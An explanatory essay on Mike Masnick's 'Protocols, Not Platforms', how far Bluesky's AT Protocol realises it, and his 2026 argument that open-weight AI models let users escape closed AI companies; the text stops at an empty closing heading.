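# Mike Masnick's "Protocols, Not Platforms" and Its Bearing on AI Governance

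## What did Masnick propose in "Protocols, Not Platforms"?

In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in August 2019, Mike Masnick proposed taking decisions about online speech away from a few large companies and giving them to users. Masnick is an American writer and entrepreneur who founded Techdirt, a blog on technology law and policy, in 1997 and runs the Copia Institute, a think tank. People now also disagree about whether to concentrate or spread control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralized power among the benefits of openly released AI models and misuse that nobody can monitor among the dangers. Masnick has since applied his argument to AI. He discloses on Techdirt that he sits on the board of Bluesky, a social network the essay inspired.

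A protocol is a public set of technical rules that anyone may use to build compatible software, as with email. A platform is an online service that one company owns and controls, such as Facebook. The switching cost is what someone usually loses by moving from one service to another, such as contacts, old messages or an audience. For AI models, the corresponding distinction is between open-weight and closed. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that it acquires in training and cannot run without. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and so run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. A model is closed if people can use it only through services its developer controls or licenses, such as a chatbot app.

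Masnick treats protocols and platforms as two ends of a range. Gmail is one company's product, but it runs on open email protocols. Facebook uses the Signal Protocol to encrypt WhatsApp messages but keeps WhatsApp closed to outside services. Masnick wants a large shift towards the open end of the range.

### Why platforms displaced protocols

The essay proposes a return to the protocols of the early internet, and it explains why they lost to platforms by comparing Usenet, a discussion system older than the web, with Reddit. Both sort conversation into topical forums with threaded replies and, often, moderators. But nobody owned Usenet. Many separate servers passed posts to one another, each server's operator decided which forums to carry, and people read them with whatever program they liked. A reader could also keep a "kill file", a personal list of authors or subjects to hide.

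This arrangement had drawbacks. No central authority could deal with people who set out to disrupt a forum. Newcomers had always needed time to learn the local manners, and when America Online gave its customers access in 1993, new users arrived faster than the regulars could teach them. Changes to the protocol required agreement among many parties, and even small changes took considerable work and were not always adopted everywhere. Starting a new forum could require approval. On Reddit, starting a forum is easy and the company's engineers can change whatever they want, but users have far less say in those changes.

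Masnick thinks money was perhaps the largest problem for protocols. Deja News built one of the first web interfaces to Usenet, with a good search engine, and tried various business models before Google acquired it in 2001. Volunteers did most of the work of maintaining protocols, and the work suffered as a result. His example is OpenSSL, security software on which a very large share of the internet relied. The project had one full-time worker when researchers found a serious flaw in the software in 2014. A platform's owner, by contrast, could sell advertising and spend the proceeds on new features that attracted more users, who then stayed because leaving had become difficult. Advertising also gave the owner a reason to collect ever more data about users.

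### Why central moderation cannot satisfy everyone

Once a company controls what appears on its service, people hold it responsible for that content. By 2019 Facebook and YouTube were promising to hire thousands of moderators, but Masnick argues that no amount of hiring would end the complaints. He gives two reasons, though he does not clearly separate them.

People disagree about which posts a platform company should remove. Harassment, trolling and hate speech have no settled definitions, and one person may intend a post as a strong opinion while another experiences it as harassment, without either being wrong. Deleting the post angers its author and everyone who wanted to read it, while leaving it up angers those who complained. Moderators will also mistakenly leave up some posts that the company's rules forbid and remove others that the rules allow. They review an enormous volume of material,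 often for low wages and with very little time for each item, and much of the context they need is unavailable or too expensive to look up.

A few months later, Masnick named this point in Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), which holds that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". He modelled the name on the theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Masnick argues from conflicting demands rather than giving a formal proof. In a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2023), he denies that companies should give up or that they cannot do better.

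Masnick proposes letting users choose among several sets of moderation rules. This would ease the disagreement, because two people who define harassment differently would no longer need a single ruling. It would do much less to reduce mistakes, because whoever supplies the rules would still have to sort the same large volume of posts, probably with less money than Facebook has.

### One network, many filters

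Masnick's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a network that everyone shares, with open competition in everything built on it. A protocol would carry everyone's posts, and any company, charity or hobbyist could build an interface to it, meaning the app or website that people look at. Each interface would reach all users and posts from its first day, so a rival to Facebook would not have to rebuild Facebook and then persuade a few hundred million people to move.

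Moderation happens at the same outer layer, where users choose moderation filters, which are sets of rules that determine which posts they see. Few people would want to write such rules themselves, so Masnick expects others to offer them. Someone who cares about civil liberties might subscribe to a filter from the American Civil Liberties Union, and someone who mostly wants news might use an interface from the *New York Times*. Masnick's condition is that users must be able to inspect, share and adjust the rules. A person could adopt an organization's entire filter and then ask for more posts about the European Union.

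The third part is the data store. Today a social network keeps its users' posts, contacts and history on its own machines. Under Masnick's plan, each user would keep them in an encrypted store, probably in the cloud with a specialist company that could not read them. An interface would need the user's permission to access any of the data. The user would decide what it could see and for how long, and could check how it had used the data and revoke its access. Masnick admits that a dishonest service might keep its own copy. He suggests designing the protocol so that services fetch data from the store each time they need it, and users get a warning if a service seems to be using its own copy, but he does not explain how anyone would detect this.

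Masnick cites email as evidence that such a system can restrain even a dominant company. Gmail is by far the best-known email service, yet its users can write to anyone on any other service, read their Gmail in another company's program, and export their contacts and old messages and leave. Google knows they can leave, so it has reason to treat them well. *Can Jack Dorsey Reinvent the Internet by Making Twitter More Like Email?* (Masnick, 2019), a shorter version of the argument written for the magazine *Reason*, contrasts this with Facebook Messenger. People who leave Messenger lose their history and can no longer reach anyone who stays, and people banned by Facebook cannot continue the same conversations elsewhere.

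The comparison is a good one, but it makes leaving Gmail sound easier than it is. People with a gmail.com address cannot take it to another provider, so they have to tell every bank, employer and friend about the new one. Only people who own their domain name avoid this. Masnick also gives no figures on how many people leave Gmail, and no case in which the fear of losing them changed what Google did. Email shows that a protocol can keep switching relatively easy while one provider grows very large. Masnick infers how strongly this restrains the provider from the provider's incentives.

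His other main example is Alex Jones, the broadcaster and conspiracy theorist behind Infowars. In August 2018, according to CJR's *Alex Jones forces tech giants to act like media companies* (2018), Apple removed five of the six Infowars podcasts, Facebook took down several of Jones's pages, and YouTube suspended a channel with more than 2.4 million subscribers. The companies acted within a short time of one another, and all cited their rules on hate speech. Critics had attacked them for waiting so long, and Jones's supporters then accused them of political bias.

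Masnick argues that on a protocol, nobody would have had to make that decision for everybody. People who had long thought Jones dishonest would have filtered him out years earlier. Others, including the providers of filters and interfaces, could have done so after some particularly bad episode. His most devoted followers would have kept listening. Jones would still be able to speak, but he would lose much of his audience, roughly in proportion to how many people objected to him. This works only if the popular filters exclude him, and nothing in the design makes them do so. Masnick is betting that most people, or the organizations they trust to choose for them, would prefer to filter him out.

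### Paying for it

Because lack of money was a major reason the older protocols failed, the essay suggests several sources of revenue. Data stores could charge for extra space or security, and interfaces could sell subscriptions. Advertising could use less personal data, as Google's original advertisements did by responding to a person's current search. A car maker, for example, could advertise in a community of car enthusiasts. Users might also offer their own data to advertisers in return for discounts.

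Masnick is most interested in a crypto token, a digital currency tied to the protocol. If running or using the protocol requires the token, and its supply is fixed or grows only on a schedule announced in advance, then demand for the token and its price rise as more people use the network. The organization that maintains the protocol keeps a share of the tokens from the start and can use them to fund its work as they gain value. Developers of interfaces and filters could also receive tokens, perhaps based on how many users they bring in, provided somebody finds a way to stop them from inventing users. Masnick compares a token to a share in a company, except that its value depends on the use of the whole network rather than one firm's profits.

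This would reward growth, and Masnick grants that it could encourage services to take up too much of people's time. He answers that a rival interface could win users by showing them less. He does not discuss what happens to the maintenance budget when a token's price falls.

In the comments under *Protocols, Not Platforms*, the Techdirt post announcing the essay, a reader pressed Masnick on revenue, pointing out that the most lucrative advertisements draw on the most detailed data. Masnick agreed that this was so in 2019 but doubted that it would last, partly because he thinks advertisers overrate targeting. The same reader complained that he had not specified a protocol. Masnick replied that he had written about a concept for a series by legal scholars and had not meant it as a technical paper. In the post, he wrote of his proposal, "I don't know that it will work."

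### The objections Masnick raises himself

In a section headed "What Might Not Work," Masnick first considers complexity. People do not want to adjust dozens of settings or assemble a service out of parts, and platforms have become very good at doing this for them. A single company can also make its own systems work together faster than several companies can. He replies that ease of use would be one of the main things interfaces compete on, and that faster broadband and better software have narrowed the gap in speed.

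Large platforms such as Facebook and Twitter profit from their control, but Masnick thinks some might give it up because moderation was costing them more each year and earning them only blame. A protocol would move that burden to others. A company that had failed in a market might also back a protocol to weaken the winner, as Google might against Facebook, and a successful token could make the protocol worth more than the platform. Part of this came true as early as December 2019, when Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay in announcing the team that became Bluesky. Masnick welcomed the news in *Reason* but thought it would probably come to little, because nobody had ever turned a closed platform into an open protocol.

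Masnick's answer on filter bubbles is the weakest part of the essay. He raises the usual worry, that people who choose their own filters will see only what they already believe, when he imagines voters taking a filter from their political party. He promises to show that the effect would be limited, but he never returns to the voter who reads only the party's selection. Instead, he mostly discusses whether trolls and neo-Nazis would gather in corners of the network and flourish there. He expects the popular filters to quarantine them, and points out that the alternative services such people set up after Facebook and Twitter expelled them have not grown much. But those services stayed small after central bans, which he wants to do without. On a shared protocol, the same people would remain on the same network as everyone else, and anyone could reach them by changing filters.

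Masnick states openly that his proposal assumes most disputed content lies in a grey area where reasonable people differ. He excludes child sexual abuse material, revenge pornography, stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) from that grey area, and leaves them mainly to law enforcement, with some help from investigative reporters. He notes that criminal communities already exist on the dark web and that the police already pursue them there. He sees little reason why a protocol would change that, and thinks an open network might be easier to monitor.

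The reply falls short for some of these offences. A filter keeps its user from seeing a post, but revenge pornography harms its victim because other people see it, and no setting on the victim's own account can prevent that. On a platform, the victim can at least ask one company to delete the material.

### Software as judge and as agent

The body of the essay mentions AI by name only once, as a tool that companies were buying to spot contentious posts sooner. Masnick wrote that no technical system could properly take context or intent into account, and that a computer could not recognize satire or hyperbole that would be obvious to any human reader. He was describing the software of 2019, but his argument does not depend on its limits, because readers would still disagree about whether a joke should stay up even if a program could recognize every joke.

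Masnick makes no argument about AI governance. He does not discuss who should be allowed to build or release AI models, or what tests models should pass before release.

He does, however, imagine a business in "agents", programs that would sit between a user's data store and various services and carry out tasks for the user. His simplest example scans the network for news on a chosen topic and sends an alert. Civil society groups could use agents to monitor hate groups, and someone with a stalker could use one to look for threatening posts and notify the police. The word now covers far more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and adapt as it carries out complex tasks, with little or no human oversight. Masnick has since built something close to the agent he described. In Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking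 Back The Open Web*, from March 2026, he reports that his task manager, made with an AI coding tool, scans Bluesky for anything that needs his attention and includes it in a briefing each morning.

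## How far has Bluesky put the proposal into practice?

Bluesky has built most of the parts Masnick asked for in 2019, yet about 98% of the accounts on its network are still on the company's servers. Both sides of the argument over whether Bluesky is decentralized accept that most users rely on one company, but they disagree about how much that matters if those users could leave.

### From Twitter project to separate company

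When Jack Dorsey cited the essay in December 2019, he wanted an open protocol that Twitter could adopt. Twitter paid for the early work, and Jay Graber came to lead it. In *Why I'm Joining The Bluesky Board* (Techdirt, August 2024), Masnick calls Graber the most serious and thoughtful person he had spoken to about the essay.

*Bluesky corporate ownership and structure*, a collection of public statements on the blog snarfed.org, describes how Bluesky separated from Twitter. Bluesky became a company in late 2021. Twitter gave it $13 million without taking a stake, on the sole condition that it develop technology for open and decentralized public conversation. Bluesky therefore remained independent when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and showed no interest in turning Twitter into a protocol.

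Dorsey held one of the three seats on Bluesky's board. In May 2024 a user on X (formerly Twitter) asked whether he was still on the board, and he answered "no". The blog post *Coming Off the Bench for Bluesky* attributes his departure to Bluesky's decision to put community safety ahead of hands-off decentralization. Masnick, who had come to view the company more favourably, took over Dorsey's seat that August and wrote that Bluesky was closer than any other service to what his essay described.

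Masnick was still on Bluesky's board in 2026. He mentioned the seat in a Techdirt post on 1 September, and Sifa ID's *Mike Masnick*, a profile on a professional network, listed it as current at the start of December. When he announced his appointment, he mentioned neither pay nor shares. Jeromy Johnson, a Bluesky engineer, once wrote that Dorsey held a small number of shares for serving on the board, and called this standard practice. Masnick promised to disclose his role and to hand stories to colleagues where his two jobs conflict. The Desk's *Bluesky appoints Mike Masnick to board of directors* (2024) points out that the problem also arises whenever Techdirt criticizes other social networks, because they compete with Bluesky.

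Graber stepped down as chief executive in March 2026. Bluesky (2026) announced in July that her interim replacement, Toni Schneider, would take the job permanently, with Graber as chief innovation officer and chair of the board. Schneider used to run Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Bluesky raised $100 million in 2025 in a round led by Bain Capital Crypto, according to *Notable links* (2026). Bluesky's founders had planned for new managers and investors with other priorities. Masnick wrote in 2024 that they were designing the system to withstand a future version of their own company.

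### What happens to a post

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open protocol that its engineers designed. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as having several interchangeable providers for every part of the system.

Each account has a permanent identifier, a string of characters that few users ever see, and a handle, which is a domain name such as alyssa.bsky.social. For most accounts, a public register called the PLC directory records which server holds the account's data and which cryptographic keys control it. When a user writes a post, the app saves it on that server, called a personal data server, which also holds the user's likes, follows and earlier posts. A relay collects new records from all the data servers and sends them out as one public stream. A service called the App View indexes this stream so that an app can show complete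 threads, search results and like counts.

Two kinds of optional service affect what people see. A feed generator selects and ranks posts, and anyone can build one. A labeller labels posts or accounts under its own published policy, and apps can use the labels to hide a post or put a warning on it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains that a labeller is an ordinary account with one extra entry in its identity record, so anyone can set one up without approval.

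Much of this matches the essay. The data server corresponds to Masnick's data store, separate apps to his competing interfaces, and feeds and labellers to his moderation filters. But he wanted the store to be encrypted and open only with the user's permission, and the AT Protocol works by copying everything to anyone who asks. Even the list of people a user has blocked is public. A user can delete a post but cannot make every service that copied it delete it too. Bluesky is working on the problem, and listed a specification for "permissioned data" among its releases in the first half of 2026.

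The AT Protocol also has no token, although tokens were Masnick's favourite way to pay for a protocol's maintenance. Bluesky has instead been funded by Twitter and then by investors, and its first paid service was custom domain names. One company with shareholders therefore funds most of the work on the protocol, a dependence Masnick had hoped to avoid.

### What an account can take with it

*Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* describes how Waag Futurelab, a Dutch research institute, moved its account to Eurosky, a non-profit host with servers in Germany. The account kept its posts, followers and record of interactions. The PLC directory now lists a different server for the account, but the account's identifier is the same, so followers did not have to do anything.

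An account that moves in this way still relies on Bluesky for several things. Bluesky runs the PLC directory. It cannot forge a change to an account's entry, because each change needs a signature from the account's own keys, but it could refuse to record one. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) reports that direct messages still pass through Bluesky's servers, whichever host a user chooses. Anyone who stays on the Bluesky app also relies on Bluesky's index. Bluesky also owns every handle that ends in bsky.social and could give it to somebody else, which users can avoid by using a domain name they own as their handle.

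The sharpest technical disagreement was over the keys. Bluesky's data servers hold users' keys for them, because most people would lose them. In *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024), Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote ActivityPub, the protocol that connects Mastodon and similar networks, argued that users must trust Bluesky to carry out their move to another host, and that Bluesky would control their identity even afterwards. Five days later, Bryan Newbold, a Bluesky engineer, answered on bnewbold.net that the second claim was wrong. Users can replace all of an account's keys when they move it, and the old host has no control over the account after a 72-hour recovery period.

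Newbold is right about accounts that have already moved, but someone whose host turns hostile before they move needs their own recovery key, registered in advance. Newbold conceded that the vast majority of accounts had no such key.

### Lemmer-Webber's case and Newbold's reply

Lemmer-Webber's main argument is about how messages travel. On Mastodon, as in email, a server sends a message only to the servers whose users need it, which she calls "message passing". On the AT Protocol, every message goes into one common pool, a "shared heap", and finding the replies to a post requires searching the whole pool. This gives users complete threads, but full independence takes a lot of computing resources. If 1,000 people each ran a complete copy of the network and posted once, their servers would have to handle about a million deliveries; with 10,000 people, they would have to handle a hundred million.

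She expected the cost to keep a large corporation permanently at the centre. In November 2024 effectively only one relay was in use, and the storage needed to run one had grown from one terabyte to about five in four months. She concluded that Bluesky was not decentralized and that it would be more honest to call it an open system with the possibility of "credible exit". The phrase is Bluesky's own and means that others can provide an equivalent service with the same data if the company fails or loses its users' trust.

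Newbold agreed with most of the facts, including that almost everyone had an account on Bluesky's servers and that most people used its app. He raised the storage figure to about 16 terabytes for a relay that kept a full archive. But he thought somebody would build a complete index of any successful public network, as Google did for the web, so a protocol should make that index easy to replace. He also argued that a non-profit could run the index, since Wikipedia and the Internet Archive already run large services as non-profits.

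Lemmer-Webber and Newbold also defined decentralization differently. For Lemmer-Webber, a decentralized system spreads power so that no participant holds particular power at the centre. Newbold preferred Mark Nottingham's definition, from a document on internet standards, under which a system is decentralized if "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". In *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), Lemmer-Webber objected that this definition leaves out power. She also quoted Nottingham's conclusion that open standards may be necessary but are not sufficient to prevent centralization, because its causes are often not technical.

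### What has changed since 2024

Relays have become cheap to run. Bluesky redesigned its relay software in 2025, and *ATmosphere Report* describes an independent developer who then ran a relay for the entire network on a Raspberry Pi, a small $50 computer. At least four operators outside Bluesky have run such relays, and one of them, sri, opened three to the public, in North America, Europe and Asia. These relays cost less partly because they don't have to keep a full archive, and sri's hold only the past 72 hours. An App View still has to index everything its users might look for, so Lemmer-Webber's objection holds up better for App Views than for relays.

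Cheap relays have not attracted many users. The developer behind microcosm, a set of free public services for the network, had planned for a surge in demand but found that a relay's only consumer was often another microcosm service. App developers can easily switch away from Bluesky's relay, but they have little reason to while it works.

Reform of the PLC directory has been slow. In September 2025, Bluesky announced plans for an independent organization to run it, according to mackuba.eu's *ATProto blog posts collection* (2025). A year later, Sifa ID's *atproto stats for nerds* still listed Bluesky as the operator. To provide some protection against its own failure, Bluesky has also given microcosm's developer a grant to build a public copy of all the network's public data, according to *Introducing Hubble* (2026).

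Other companies and volunteers have built many apps on the protocol. Bluesky said in July 2026 that nearly 200 had launched in four months. Some apps have little to do with short posts, such as WhiteWind, the blogging service where Newbold published his reply. He admitted there that the freedom to build new apps on a network does not make any one app decentralized.

### Where the accounts are

On 5 November 2026, bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* reported that 1.65% of accounts were outside Bluesky's servers (404,597 accounts, compared with 24.09 million on them). The total is well below the 47.4 million users reported on the same page because the share is based on a different count, from arewedecentralizedyet.online. That site takes the number of accounts on each server from Bluesky's relays and describes the result as roughly the users active since November 2023. Bridgy Fed, which copies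 in accounts from Mastodon and other networks, is the largest outside host, with 95,311 accounts. Without it, the share falls to about 1.3%.

The same site measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which economists use to study competition between firms. The index adds the squares of all percentage market shares, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 2,500 counts as highly concentrated. Bluesky's 98.35% share alone contributes about 9,670.

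Few of the accounts on other hosts moved there from Bluesky. Sifa ID tracks moves by comparing successive entries in the PLC directory, and by 7 September 2026 it had recorded 21,853 departures from Bluesky to another host and 296 arrivals. That is fewer than one departure for every thousand accounts on Bluesky's servers. Eurosky gained the most, with 14,717 accounts. Blacksky, a community with its own host, relay and moderation rules, had about 42,000 accounts, but fewer than 4,000 of them had moved there from another host.

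The raw directory is a misleading measure of how many people use hosts outside Bluesky. Sifa ID estimates that nearly 39% of registered accounts are outside Bluesky, but almost all of those are junk. A single spam host had registered 42 million identities, and none of the ones Sifa ID sampled worked.

Even people with a political reason to move their accounts away from Bluesky have mostly stayed. *Despite hopes for EU sovereignty, just 2% of MEPs on the Atmosphere* (2026) found that 213 members of the European Parliament had accounts on the network at the end of November 2026, and 208 of them kept their accounts with Bluesky, an American company. Many may not know they have a choice. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), an early study, notes that Bluesky runs the default data servers. Masnick considers it a strength that most users never notice the underlying system.

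### How much power the exit moves

So far the open design has given Bluesky's users somewhere else to go but has taken little power away from the company. The design's defenders can reply that an exit restrains a company even when few people use it, as Masnick argued about Gmail. Bluesky provided a little evidence for this in 2023, when it said that advertising could not be its main business because users would always be free to leave. But investors were paying its costs at the time, and it has not yet had to choose between its users' freedom and its own survival. Eurosky and Blacksky show that independent hosts can serve tens of thousands of accounts, but no one has tried to move millions at once.

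In the meantime, Bluesky remains a chokepoint, a point where one party can cut off or pressure everyone who depends on the system. In Masnick's account of Alex Jones, a protocol meant that nobody had to decide for everybody. When Bluesky removes someone from its app, it comes close to deciding for everybody, although that person can move to another host and remain visible in other apps. Governments can use the chokepoint too. Particle News reported in March 2026 that laws requiring websites to check users' ages had led Bluesky to block access from Mississippi. The protocol still let people there use another company's app, if they knew of one and its operator was willing to take the legal risk.

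## Why does Masnick want AI models that people can run themselves?

Masnick expects the companies behind closed AI models to eventually treat their users the way social networks treated theirs, and he thinks people who can run a model on their own hardware will be able to leave. He made this case in 2026 in a March article about building software with AI, a June essay about chokepoints, and an August reply to Mark Zuckerberg.

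### Building software by describing it

The March article on Techdirt begins with Masnick's memories of the web in the mid-1990s. A browser could show the code behind any page, so he copied the code for a "sliding doors" effect from an online magazine called Fray, changed it, and had his own version a week later. He thinks two developments that reinforced each other ended this kind of amateur building. Newer web technologies such as CSS and JavaScript made far better sites possible, but using them well took expertise. Social networks then offered people a text box and a ready audience, which removed most of the reason to learn.

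Masnick believes coding agents can reverse both. These programs write, run and correct software from a description in ordinary language. His most striking example is a video-conferencing tool with features he had wanted for years but could not find in any product. He described it to an agent one Saturday, and the agent built it in less time than he took to build a fence in his yard, which occupied most of the day. He has since used the tool for staff meetings. He also rebuilt a commercial writing assistant, Lex, inside his own task manager, and a few times a week he has an agent change something in it that annoys him.

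He accepts that such code may be buggy or insecure, and that people who cannot read it cannot check it. But he argues that these problems matter for products with millions of customers and much less for a personal tool that only its maker uses. The video tool does not fit that description well, because his colleagues' conversations also pass through it.

Open protocols give these home-made tools something to connect to. Masnick's agent can read his Bluesky feed because the AT Protocol allows it, whereas a company that grants access to its own service can withdraw that access at any time. He also thinks that open protocols have spread slowly because only technical people could build on them, and that agents remove this obstacle.

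### "Switching landlords"

Masnick recommends agents including Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies that keep their best models closed. He himself objects that using OpenAI to escape from Meta would be "just switching landlords".

Masnick thinks paying customers of a closed model have more control than users of a social network, because the company generally does not train on their data. But his argument rests mainly on open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and Mistral, which some people can run on their own hardware without a cloud service. He runs a Qwen model at home and uses local models when he can. He finds it slower and less sophisticated than the leading closed models, but thinks such models are already good enough for many personal tools. He argues that AI started out under companies' control and is becoming more open, the reverse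 of social media, which was decentralized until companies took it over.

Masnick does not say which agent built the video tool, or whether a model on his own computer could have built it. The tool is his best evidence that AI gives ordinary people new power, but a closed model may have built it. His evidence that people can do without the large companies comes from a weaker model.

Paying customers can also become locked in. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, James Landay calls a closed frontier model "the ultimate walled garden" and argues that leaving gets harder as the service accumulates a person's history. Alex Komoroske, in a guest article on Techdirt in June 2025, also focused on who holds a user's context, the information about a person that an AI system draws on. Masnick is more hopeful in his June 2026 essay. He writes that users of agents are discovering that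 the model is a small part of what they value, and that they can keep their data and context in files they control. This is true of someone like Masnick, who keeps his task manager on his own machine, but someone who only talks to a chatbot app leaves most of that history with the company.

### Chokepoints and "despotification"

Liberalism.org published the June essay, *Enshittification, Despotification, and the Open Internet*, a day before Masnick summarized it in Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint*. The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* is a later version. Masnick contrasts a protester in Cairo in January 2011, who held up a sign praising Facebook as a weapon against injustice, with Zuckerberg sitting in front of the incoming cabinet at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Facebook was already a centralized platform in 2011, and Masnick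 thinks the incentives that come with central control needed time to take effect.

He traces those incentives to advertising. Once anyone could publish online for free, attention became scarce, and Google and Facebook sold it to advertisers. Collecting data for advertisers required more control over what people saw. Users accepted this because they had too much to read and the platforms sorted it for them. Later they found that leaving a platform meant abandoning their community there.

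The writer Cory Doctorow calls what happens next "enshittification". A platform first treats its users well, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, and finally exploits those customers too. Masnick adds a political counterpart, "despotification", in which governments and political movements use the same chokepoints to make companies comply and to control what people can say and hear. His remedy is to make leaving easy, as it is with email, which he had already praised for this. Governments would then also gain less from seizing control of any one provider. The remedy depends on people being willing to leave, and few Bluesky users have moved to another host so far.

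Masnick thinks the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, stand to gain by repeating the pattern of winning users with a good product, making it hard for them to leave, and then exploiting them. He also thinks models are becoming interchangeable and open-weight models are improving fast, both of which work against this pattern. He writes that a model on the user's own hardware is "inherently not subject to centralized control".

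In March, Masnick wrote that AI was moving towards decentralization. In June he was less confident, saying that without deliberate effort the internet drifts towards centralization because centralization is convenient. Bluesky's experience supports his June view.

Masnick gives no example of a government using an AI company as a chokepoint, though one had occurred a few months earlier. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that, during a dispute with the Pentagon, the government deemed Anthropic a national security risk and the company had to go to court. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, guessed on the podcast Interconnects that the dispute would prove "profoundly good" for open-weight AI in the long run. If a government stops a developer from serving its customers, they can lose access to a closed model but can keep running an open-weight model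 they have already downloaded.

### Zuckerberg as an ally

In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he thinks the biggest risk from AI is that one government or entity will have too much power over it, and he wants to put the technology "in everybody's hands". Masnick replied two days later in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He shared Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power and agreed that the United States should not restrict foreign open models or distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another).

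Masnick did not believe Zuckerberg meant it. He holds Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone for turning an open web into closed stores of data, and recalls that Facebook sued people who tried to build on its service. When Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, it promised to connect Threads to the open network that uses the ActivityPub protocol. As Threads grew, Meta put that work into "maintenance mode". Masnick concludes that Meta supports openness when it is behind, and notes that Zuckerberg began warning about the dangers of concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race.

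Meta's record fits this reading. Its Llama models were open-weight, but *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, a blog post from April 2026, describes the company turning away from open releases and offering developers a waitlist. By August it was releasing open weights again, which Masnick welcomed. Anyone who had downloaded Llama kept it throughout, but Meta decided whether they got a successor.

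Masnick also dismisses "superintelligence" as a marketing term for tools that are still really bad at many things, which understates what they can do. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the longest tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, completes half the time would take a skilled person about 12 hours. Masnick's low estimate of these tools makes openness easier to defend, because weak tools are less dangerous to hand out.

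Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, raises a different objection to the manifesto that also applies to Masnick. Open weights don't change who controls computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Goodman cites Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who defended decentralized communication in the 1980s but accepted that free speech might require regulation of the infrastructure beneath it. She proposes requiring cloud companies, where necessary, to serve all customers on equal terms.

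Only large models have this problem. In April 2026, the startup Arcee released an open model with 400 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 400 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to run a model of that size must rent machines, possibly from one of the companies Goodman names. They can at least choose a host and move the same model to another one later.

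### How an open-weight model differs from a protocol

Masnick presents open protocols and open models as two halves of one project but does not compare them in detail, and they are less alike than he suggests.

| | Protocol | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build on it? | Anyone who follows the published rules | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence |
| What does switching cost? | Little, if identity, contacts and data can move | Little, if the user keeps their own records; some tools need adjusting |
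| Who sets the rules for use? | Each service, or users through their filters | Whoever runs the copy, within the licence |
| Who can change it? | Its maintainers, if enough services adopt the change | Anyone can alter their own copy; few can afford to train a successor |
| Who pays? | Volunteers, donors or companies maintain it; operators run services | The developer pays for training; whoever runs it pays for computing |

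A protocol is an agreement, so it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Email would be useless to someone who was its only user. A model, though expensive to train, works just as well for one person as for a million. In this respect Masnick's case is stronger for AI than for social media, because people can change models without losing touch with their friends.

But models go out of date much faster than protocols. Email servers still follow rules first published in 1982. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls Llama 2, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, yet hardly anyone would choose it for a coding agent today. A community can maintain an old protocol cheaply, while users of open models need somebody to keep paying for new ones.

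Open weights also lack what Masnick loved about the early web, where he could see how a page worked by reading its code. In *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. People can download these models and train them further on their own examples, but they cannot see what went into the models or reproduce them.

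The Model Context Protocol is a closer match for what Masnick proposed in 2019, though he doesn't mention it in the March article or the June essay. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Someone who wants an AI system to use their calendar sets up a small program called a server. The AI application gets a list of available actions from the server, such as finding or adding an appointment, and uses them as needed. The same server works with any application that supports the protocol, whether the model behind it is open or closed. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December.

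The Model Context Protocol lets products from competing companies work together, as email does. It makes switching models easier because users do not have to rebuild their connections. It does not require a company to hand over what its chatbot remembers about a user, and it does not change who can afford to train a model.

### How far open models trail

In March 2026, Masnick estimated that open models were roughly six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

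Other estimates are somewhat longer. Based on the length of tasks that models could complete, Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months in September, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander puts the gap at about six months and thinks it has been stable for several years.

All these figures describe the best open models, not the ones that fit on a home computer. They support Masnick's claim that users don't have to depend on a closed model, but they show little about how well someone could manage without renting hardware.

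### Who pays for the next model?

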